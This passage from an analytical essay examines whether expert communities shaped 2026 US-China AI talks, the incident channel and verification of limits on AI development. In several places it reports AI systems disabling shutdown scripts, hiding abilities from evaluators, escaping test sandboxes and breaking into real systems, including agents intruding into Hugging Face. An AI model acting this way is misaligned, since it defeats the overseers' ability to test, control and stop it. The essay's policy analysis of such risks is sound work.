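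Evidence from inside each case can partly make up for the small number of cases. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan's failure as a single observation that one large shock could have reversed, and they learn more from how officials formed their beliefs and made particular decisions than from the failure itself.

### Larger comparisons

Some studies of environmental cooperation compare several cases, unlike the single-case studies that Cross found too common. In *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues compared fourteen regimes, meaning sets of international rules and the bodies that run them. They used case studies and statistical analysis to assess how far each regime changed behaviour and how close it came to solving the problem. Their explanations included how sharply governments' interests conflicted, how well people understood the problem,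 and how much capacity the parties had to solve it.

Miles and colleagues judged the ozone regime effective and the Mediterranean Action Plan ineffective, though Haas had found influential scientists behind both. He may still be right that Mediterranean governments with such scientists did more than their neighbours, but having such scientists in several governments did not make the whole plan work well.

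In 2006, Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn described a later database of 23 environmental regimes. Even if every regime in it had expert advocates on all sides, the upper bound on the share without them would be 12 percent, compared with 19 percent for the fourteen regimes in the earlier study. Neither project was designed to measure whether regimes had such advocates, and knowledge about a problem does not mean that each capital has them. Both projects also start with regimes that already exist, so they cannot show how often talks fail for lack of experts.

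There seems to be no comparable dataset on expert advocates in arms control. A useful one would start from a list of negotiations, including those that collapsed, and have people rate each country's specialists without knowing how the talks ended.

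## Who argues for AI safety in the United States and China

The constituency scale also applies to countries that have not yet reached an agreement. The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence, and in May 2026 their leaders agreed to start official talks about AI. Both countries have specialists who want limits on it. The Americans have argued for limits longer and ask for more, but the best-known Chinese advocates may be better placed to advise their government.

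Advocates of AI safety worry about different risks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, uses three categories from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that Britain commissioned: misuse by criminals or terrorists, malfunctions of AI systems, and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. The most alarming malfunction is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Some researchers think this will become more likely if AI systems do the research to build better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement.

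In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test at the American company OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After the incident, advocates in both countries had a real example to cite.

### American advocates and their opponents

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included university scientists, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two months later Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to the Senate.

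Company leaders and staff have since become the most vocal advocates. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Anthropic also wants independent monitors inside AI companies. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that the company described existential dangers in its share-offering prospectus, and that one of its researchers resigned, warning that AI's makers sincerely believe it could "kill us all" within a decade.

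Other American experts think these fears are exaggerated. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, has for years dismissed talk of extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" and will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They argued that governments should prepare for accidents and misuse rather than restrict development.

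Opponents of limits on AI also have allies in government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Donald Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that suit it. Trump favours industry self-regulation and wants to keep the American lead over China, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026).

### A testing centre without a director

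The federal government's main AI testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let it test their advanced models, but it cannot stop them from releasing anything.

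In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of CAISI's parent institute became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

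It had still not resumed in November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a request for the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hope the arrangement will bring more attention and money to the centre, which has a budget of only $10 million a year. The change may give the testers better access to decisions but make it harder for them to say anything unwelcome.

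Trump has also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it has 120 days from its first meeting, on 15 October, to work out how the government should handle AI. Its job includes preventing "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, though the leaders told companies to report incidents promptly and one of them will build a system for doing so (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

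The task force has asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks in three areas, including "model control and accountability", as Gold reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). That gives people who worry about loss of control a chance to make their case. But Sacks, one of their best-known critics, became co-chair of the advisers' council in March and may help decide what the assessment says.

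Company heads have easy access to the US president. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI attended a White House lunch on 29 September, according to a photograph caption in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Several of these companies have warned about the risks of AI, but they also want to sell it, and their leaders' attendance does not show that they asked for restraint.

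### How China got its safety association

A few Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how this small group gained a place in policy discussions. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry published ethical norms that required AI to remain under human control. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired the body. At the time, regulators were mostly concerned with keeping politically sensitive material off the internet.

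International contacts gave the group more standing. In 2023, prominent Chinese academics signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, and that November the Chinese government joined the American and British governments at an AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes there, and some of the Chinese scientists began to want one for China.

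In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, but did not make clear which risks they meant. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutes and websites, each apparently hoping to become the national body, but the government avoided choosing among them. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that includes Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry.

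Its best-known figures have unusually good connections:

- Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, has received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping. In 2024 Yao told a conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".
- Xue Lan chairs a national committee of experts on AI governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet.
- Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, runs a security studies centre at Tsinghua and announced the association to the English-speaking world.
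- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, heads a safety institute in Beijing and has warned the UN Security Council about extinction.

### Did China build it for foreigners?

Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. Much evidence supports this. When they wrote, the association had no apparent staff, researchers or budget of its own, and it did not test models. It debuted abroad, and its website seemed to exist only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

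A government that sees other countries sending safety institutes to meetings may create one so that it can attend, which resembles what Johnston, in his study of Chinese arms control diplomats, called mimicry. But the people who run CnAISDA held their views before it existed. The 2021 norms came two years before the first foreign safety institute. Several member organisations also test models for dangerous capabilities, though Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

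The experts have also brought foreign ideas into Chinese practice. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to set thresholds at which they would act to reduce a risk, but only one Chinese company signed at the time. A Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry then wrote its own commitments, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

CnAISDA may have begun largely as a way to speak to foreigners, but it could still give its members more influence at home, as the Mediterranean plan did for marine scientists. The evidence so far shows that China's advocates have gained a platform, but not that they have persuaded the government to restrain its companies.

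### The national framework and the charge of fearmongering

Official Chinese documents now discuss loss of control of AI in some detail. The first version of a national AI safety framework, published in September 2024, said a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the second version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle.

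Officials released National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). The framework says that AI has begun to accelerate its own progress, and that people need to watch whether this progress will outpace their ability to foresee and control it. It describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test and into real systems to improve their scores.

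The same document makes innovation the first priority. It lists loss of control among dozens of other risks, including biased data, illegal content and foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the prevailing official view is that AI is powerful but governable. Xi has nevertheless repeated that AI must stay under human control.

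The Chinese government rejects much of the American alarm about AI. Thorbecke reports that it has called some of the warnings "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's proposal was received similarly, and an analyst at the research group Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, worries about advanced AI, but his September article was about the threat that American models pose to Chinese infrastructure. A government worried about that threat may want to limit its rival's AI but not its own.

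Company leaders in China disagree too. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, co-wrote a recent paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy". Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that developers might need to speed up to "also feel the risks". Huawei sells AI chips, so it would gain if developers sped up.

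### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society thinks the official talks face both distrust and a practical problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know best how to test advanced AI have little authority over it, and the officials with authority mostly cannot test it.

| | Who can test advanced AI | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI; the companies; nuclear weapons laboratories, for nuclear and radiological risks | The White House, the Treasury (which leads the talks), the Commerce Department and the security agencies |
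| China | The Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes; the companies | The party leadership, the internet regulator, the economic planning commission and the security services |

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has a small staff and a department that rarely deals with AI. The National Security Agency knows a lot about hacking but was not set up to judge a model's general behavior. China's foreign ministry can negotiate, but it depends heavily on outside experts, especially Xue's institute at Tsinghua, and cannot give orders to the internet regulator or the army.

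The nuclear laboratories are a partial exception on the American side. Since April 2024 they have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether the models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. In June 2026 Trump also ordered a classified process to test new models for hacking ability. The government asks companies for up to 30 days' access to a model before its release, but they can refuse.

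The Asia Society supports its argument with the first official US-Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and generalist White House staff ran the American side, and the channel ended after the change of president. This is only one case, and a new administration might have dropped the channel even if engineers had been in charge. Expert delegations don't guarantee success either, since the 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts did not lead to a complete ban on nuclear tests.

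A country can rate 3 on the constituency scale and still have nobody who combines technical knowledge with the power to act. Jerome Wiesner, for example, could tell the president what was wrong with American missile defence but had no authority over it. This gap would matter most for a demanding agreement, because someone has to define a dangerous capability, test for it and then make a company comply.

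Xiao uses the same phrase for a slightly different division, in which companies, universities and specialist groups have most of the knowledge and governments have the authority. In that case, enlarging CAISI would help only if the companies kept telling it what they knew.

Britain has gone further towards closing the gap. Its AI Security Institute, which is part of the government, tests models for risks such as cyberattacks. It started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and its current budget is about eight times CAISI's. The institute has also approached Chinese organisations, which few American officials have done. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around one of the institute's sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), according to The Straits Times. Thorbecke credits an American company, Frontier Security, with finding that the model had exploited a loophole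 in a sandbox. Britain can share the results of such tests with both powers, but it has little authority over the companies that build most of the leading models.

### The unofficial dialogues

Specialists from the two countries also meet without their governments. Yao and several Western scientists convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met near Oxford in October 2023 and later in Beijing and Venice. Their 2024 Beijing statement proposed red lines that no AI should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping build weapons of mass destruction, or deceiving its makers.

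The Brookings Institution in Washington and Fu's centre at Tsinghua have run another dialogue, on AI and national security, since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that two participants published proposals shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted to stop AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons and proposed a military hotline for AI incidents.

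Their main fear is that a malfunction will look like an attack. If one country's defensive software responds automatically to a suspicious signal, the other may have only minutes to decide whether its rival has started a war. Jiang also wanted the governments to define "meaningful human control", because both could promise it and mean different things. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a hotline would help. Chinese officials declined American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has decided how to respond.

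The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue includes people who used to work in government, and its ideas help inform official talks. Scientists have more trouble meeting. Xiao writes that direct contact between American and Chinese researchers has become increasingly limited, and wants meetings in third countries, where participants would not risk problems with future travel.

### Are they an epistemic community?

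No published study seems to apply Haas's four criteria to AI safety. The scientists in the International Dialogues meet the first criterion, shared values, fairly easily. They think that people should remain in control of AI and that avoiding catastrophe matters more than winning a race.

Their causal beliefs overlap less. They agree that a very capable system might deceive people and resist control, but disagree about what would make this more likely. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, thinks that releasing powerful models for anyone to download could cause a catastrophe. Fu has publicly argued that openness makes problems easier to find. This disagreement matters because open models are a large part of what Chinese companies offer.

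Standards of evidence are weaker still. The International AI Safety Report, which had Chinese advisers, gives the field a common summary of the research. In 1959, seismologists had earthquakes that both sides could measure, but AI tests are hard to compare because the American order makes its benchmark secret and CAISI has stopped publishing. Chinese researchers say they need access to a model to assess it properly, which people in Washington can easily take for an attempt to get American technology. Even a test done in good faith may mislead if models hide their abilities from evaluators, as some have, according to the Chinese framework.

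The same scientists can sign a list of red lines, but the wider field wants quite different policies. Amodei wants to slow the most advanced work, Sisson and Jiang want to prevent an accidental war, and Xiao would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals. These aims are compatible, but the field does not agree on which should come first.

The companies' commercial interests are a more serious problem. Haas expected experts to withdraw from a debate if their causal beliefs proved wrong, and a company with a product to sell would find that hard. Amodei may be sincere, but a worldwide slowdown could also protect Anthropic's lead. A prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity because companies have to tell investors about serious risks. The researcher who resigned is more credible, having given up a job to say the same thing.

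University scientists have fewer commercial motives, but in China they depend on the state. University presidents there are generally party officials, and research priorities have to fit national aims. Yuri Ovchinnikov's example suggests that scientists in this position may learn to ask for what the government already wants to fund. This may help explain why China's AI safety advocates seldom call for a slowdown.

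The scientists around the International Dialogues are close to being an epistemic community, but fall short mainly because their shared standards of evidence are weak. AI safety as a whole is a looser alliance of researchers, companies and security experts. Such an alliance was enough for the ABM Treaty and might be enough for a narrow agreement on AI.

### Rating the two countries

| Country | What its leading advocates want | Rating | Organised expert opposition |
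|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Testing, independent monitors and, for some, a slower pace | 2, possibly 3 | Strong, with allies in government |
| China | Red lines, testing and human control | 3, possibly 2 | Unclear |

The United States clearly has specialists who argue for restraint, so a rating of 0 or 1 would be wrong, but it is uncertain how much access they have to decision-makers. Company leaders can see the president, but the White House removed a CAISI director for having worked at the company that argues hardest for limits. A reader who counts the heads of AI companies as advocates could reasonably give a 3. The rating could change quickly, because the task force should finish its work in February 2027.

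China's rating is less certain. Xue's official posts justify a 3 by the standard used to give the Soviet physicists a 3 for the ABM Treaty. But holding these posts doesn't prove that anyone takes Xue's advice, and official language about human control may reflect the party's own wish for order more than the influence of Yao or Xue. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, notes that technical research on the safety of advanced AI is newer in China, so its government also has fewer specialists to consult.

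Delegation lists would help settle the question, as Haas suggested for earlier negotiations. The Asia Society plans to check whether the Chinese team includes Zeng Yi. His inclusion would be better evidence of access than anything in the framework, particularly if he were allowed to speak.

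## What each view predicts for agreements on AI

The United States and China both have specialists who argue for limits on AI, and some of them can reach officials. So even someone who thinks every side needs its own experts could expect the two governments to sign an agreement. The three views differ more on how much each government will give up and whether it will keep a promise the other cannot check.

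### Four kinds of agreement

An incident channel, which lets one government warn the other that an AI system has gone wrong, would demand the least because neither side has to stop doing anything. A declaration, such as one that humans will control military decisions, may also change little unless its wording rules out a weapon that one side wants. Sharing testing methods is riskier, because a good test for dangerous abilities may show a rival what a government has learned about its own models. Verified limits on development, such as a cap on the computing power used to train any one model, would demand the most, because both governments would have to restrain their leading companies and let foreigners check compliance.

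| Agreement | View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Every side needs experts | Both sign, but a government sends useful warnings only if its specialists can reach the officials in charge | Prompt warnings from a government that keeps its specialists away from the channel |
| | One country's experts can be enough | One country's specialists work out what to report, and the other government adopts their rules | The second government adopts the rules only after its own specialists press for them |
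| | Bargaining | Both sign because it is cheap, and each sends warnings that protect itself | A government reports an embarrassing incident that its rival would never have noticed |
| Human control of military decisions | Every side needs experts | Both sign, but armed forces change their plans only where their own specialists press them | An army with no such specialists gives up an automated weapon it wanted |
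| | One country's experts can be enough | Both governments come to use one country's definition of human control | Each keeps a definition that suits the weapons it already has |
| | Bargaining | The wording allows everything that both sides plan to do | The wording forbids a weapon that one side was about to deploy, and that side gets nothing in return |
| Shared testing methods | Every side needs experts | The methods come into use only where local testers want them and have access to models | A government applies the tests although its own specialists do not support them |
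| | One country's experts can be enough | One country's testers write the methods and the other country copies them | The second country studies the methods for years and does not use them |
| | Bargaining | Each side shares tests that reveal little | A government shares a test that exposes a serious weakness in its own models |
| Verified limits on development | Every side needs experts | No agreement unless both countries rate 3 | A country rated 0 or 1 freely accepts limits and inspectors |
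| | One country's experts can be enough | An agreement is possible after years of contact | Governments accept limits only where they already had advocates of their own |
| | Bargaining | An agreement comes only when neither side expects to win by racing, or when payments and penalties are large | A government that is ahead accepts limits without any payment or threat |

A country that signs up to the incident channel may still have little reason to use it. Suppose that American AI agents accidentally break into a Chinese hospital's computers. The American government puts the embarrassment of admitting it at 5 and the harm from Chinese retaliation at 100. If a warning would prevent retaliation, it is worth sending when the chance that China will mistake the break-in for an attack is above 5 percent. But if nobody in China has noticed the break-in, that chance is close to zero and the Americans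 have little reason to mention it. A channel like this therefore works best for incidents that the other side can detect.

The three views differ most clearly over verified limits, which neither government has accepted. All three can explain a vague declaration and a channel that requires little of either government, so the 2026 agreements are a poor test of any of them.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

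Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th he urged that AI stay under human control. Trump wrote the same day that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)).

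Each government published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both passages on AI, which are almost identical. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text gives the date as "in November 2026".

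The other difference is the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list calls it AI throughout. The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what both have agreed.

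Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz says it is unclear which events would be serious enough to report or what a report would contain. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

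Bessent described a fuller agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways of keeping human judgment in command. This is the closest either government has come to shared testing methods, but Bessent was describing what he hoped to discuss, and China had not accepted it.

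Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it.

The next day Bessent told CNBC about an understanding on military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone choosing a single target or a program that shoots down incoming missiles, while the second would allow both without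 further human involvement as long as a person had started the operation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The one agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It does not mention guardrails or military decisions. It also does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the round due in November took place.

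| Item | In writing | What officials have said | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' September lists | Bessent expects it to cover testing and human judgment | Outsiders can see whether meetings take place, but not what anyone reveals |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September lists | Either side should be able to send prompt warnings | None for incidents that a government keeps to itself |
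| Military crisis communication | China's September list: the armed forces will conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" | – | The memorandum, if they publish it |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Not in China's account of Shenzhen | Trump, to NBC | None until somebody defines them |
| Humans in military decisions | Not in China's account of Shenzhen | Bessent, to CNBC, in two versions | None announced |

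All of this is very shallow by the standard of the earlier treaties. The Antarctic Treaty had inspectors, and the Montreal Protocol set percentage cuts and dates for meeting them. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts in the article valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The Vienna Convention of 1985, which required no cuts, is a closer match. The Montreal Protocol followed it two years later, but a weak agreement does not guarantee that a stronger one will follow.

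### Bargaining or expert advice?

Trade and finance officials did most of the negotiating. On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for economic talks, and the two teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz says Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in those talks. By putting AI on the same agenda as tariffs, Bessent appeared to be making a deal.

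Some Chinese commentators also see it as a deal. They think the US asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). Chinese state media have a reason to prefer this explanation, since it makes China look strong.

But an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai points out a more ordinary reason for putting the trade teams in charge. They had already met many times, so they gave the two governments a frequent and stable channel. The analysis also predicts that the choice will pull the talks towards trade questions such as export controls. If AI restraint were part of a bargain that included trade, we would also expect to see what each side gave up. But the United States tightened its limits on advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and its officials had said beforehand that they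 would announce no tariff deal there. The bargaining view can still explain the result, because governments don't need concessions in return for promises that require almost no sacrifice.

The case for expert influence rests on specialists' earlier proposals. In the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, Tianjiao Jiang suggested a military hotline, and both he and Melanie Sisson wanted humans to control certain attacks. A paper from Tsinghua University warned that a rival could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and argued for keeping communication channels open. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), OpenAI called for secure communication channels in the week before the September summit, though not specifically between the US and Chinese governments.

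These measures do resemble the experts' proposals, but officials could have thought of them by themselves. Diplomats know about the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and President Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China's list of September results leaves out the experts' more specific proposals, such as Sisson's limit on AI cyberattacks and Jiang's shared definition of human control. Bessent's two versions of the military understanding also suggest that nobody had settled a definition by November.

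The resemblance is weak evidence that expert advice was decisive. Suppose we start with a 50 percent chance that it was. If it was, we would have a 90 percent chance of finding earlier expert proposals for an incident channel. If it was not, we would still have a 70 percent chance, because the idea is so familiar. Finding the proposals then raises the probability only to 56 percent. A dated memorandum in which Bessent's staff copied a definition from an unofficial dialogue would be much better evidence. If we had a 40 percent chance of finding such a paper in the first case and 5 percent in the second, finding it would raise the probability from 50 to 89 percent. Failing to find one would lower it only to about 39 percent, since governments keep such papers secret for decades.

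Delegation lists may come out sooner, but they need careful reading. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Asia Society described the same American team as diplomats and White House generalists. Names and job titles are not enough when two well-informed institutions disagree about whether the same delegates were experts. A researcher would also want to know who wrote the delegates' briefing papers and whether the advice changed between drafts.

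### What the summer's incidents can explain

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, between the May and September summits. The break-in may well explain why the two governments agreed on an incident channel, but it cannot explain why they agreed to talk, since they had already done so in May.

The incident was easier for officials to grasp than any expert's paper, because they did not need to understand how AI agents work to see that the agents had attacked a real company. It also showed how a channel could be useful. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, Washington could have used a channel to assure Beijing that nobody in Washington had ordered it. The incident was probably a stronger cause of the channel than either the trade agenda or the unofficial dialogues. A draft from May or June that already included the channel would show that this is wrong.

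Even so, the incident may have had its effect by leading officials to consult experts. Haas expected crises to send leaders to specialists, as Sputnik did. His account predicts that officials asked for technical advice in August and changed their position afterwards. If they instead remembered the nuclear hotline and asked for another one, the incident was enough without the experts. Public alarm is a third possible explanation. A senior safety researcher at Anthropic warned on social media of a 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, so both presidents had reasons to be seen acting.

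### Where the analogy with arms control breaks down

Several writers had drawn lessons from arms control for AI long before these talks. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas used the history of nuclear weapons to argue that organised communities of experts can start arms control. Fujimoto and Benz drew the same lesson about experts in 2026. Maas wrote before today's AI agents existed, so his article is more useful for understanding nuclear history than current AI systems.

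Another of Maas's lessons applies directly to Shenzhen. He thought promises of meaningful human control would mostly be inadequate because of "normal accidents", a term from sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complicated system whose parts react quickly to one another, small faults can combine in ways no operator foresees. A human who must approve every strike still depends on the machine's description of the target. If that description is wrong and the human has ninety seconds to decide, they may approve the strike anyway. Both governments could therefore keep the promise Bessent described and still have the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

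Critics such as Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, of the London research institute Chatham House, doubt that the nuclear model suits AI. Their 2023 article is titled *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. The objection is strongest for inspection. The inspectors at West Valley could weigh the plutonium going in and coming out, but a finished AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes.

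Private companies also matter more here than in the nuclear and germ weapons cases. Governments ran those programmes, whereas AI companies own the leading models and know most about them. Ozone is a better comparison, since DuPont's change of position helped make a treaty possible and small Chinese firms later broke it. AI companies can also act before there is a treaty. ABC News reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in September and that Sam Altman of OpenAI scaled back some development the same month. But companies can reverse voluntary slowdowns, and Amodei worried that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

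The danger from AI is more disputed than the danger from CFCs was, even in 1987. Chemists could measure chlorine over Antarctica, but nobody can measure the chance that a future AI system will escape control. Analysts who spoke to ABC News agreed that a loss of control would threaten both countries but disagreed about how likely it was. There is also little time to settle the matter. Eight years passed between the Pugwash paper on missile defence and the ABM Treaty, but a definition of a dangerous AI model written today might be out of date within a year.

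The comparison with germ weapons is more encouraging in one respect. Soviet leaders could believe that germ weapons were terrible and still want them, because they expected them to be used against someone else. An AI system that escapes control would endanger its own country first, so a government whose experts convinced it of this would have a reason to restrain its laboratories even if nobody was checking. This argument does not apply to AI that works as intended and helps to win a war.

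### Could anyone check limits on development?

Training an advanced model takes a large number of specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors might check for secret training. While a model trains, each chip occasionally saves a trace of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer records every large training run, and inspectors later compare those records with the traces on randomly chosen chips. If a trace doesn't match any recorded run, somebody has trained a model in secret.

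The sample need not be large. If a share *f* of the chips took part in a secret run and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 2 percent of a country's chips took part in the run, checking 150 chips gives about a 95 percent chance of catching it, whether the country has ten thousand chips or a million.

The formula assumes that inspectors know about all the chips and that nobody has tampered with them. The nuclear inspectors had the same problem, since measuring plutonium at declared plants did not reveal Iraq's undeclared ones. Chips are also easier to use remotely than reactors. A register of chips inside China would miss the computing power that Chinese customers rent in other countries, a practice the American rules of November are meant to stop. As methods improve, a developer needs fewer chips to train an equally capable model,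 so a cap on computing power becomes looser every year unless the parties keep lowering it.

Inspectors have nothing comparable to count when checking a promise about military decisions. A drone that waits for a human's approval looks the same as one that does not, and an army could switch a drone between the two modes in seconds. Inspectors might examine logs of past operations, but few armed forces would show these to a rival.

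### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to reach a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the Prime Minister's Office published in November 2026.

The G20 proposal will be a useful test because it combines easy promises with a hard one. Xi already calls for human control, and both the United States and China have accepted an incident channel. Independent checks would be new for both, and in Shenzhen Trump opposed global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). If the G20 adopts everything except the checks, the bargaining view will have predicted the result best. Several members also have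 few specialists in advanced AI. If those governments accept real checks on their own companies, that would be evidence against the claim that every side needs its own experts, although a country without leading AI companies would be giving up very little.

### Expertise, verification or inducements?

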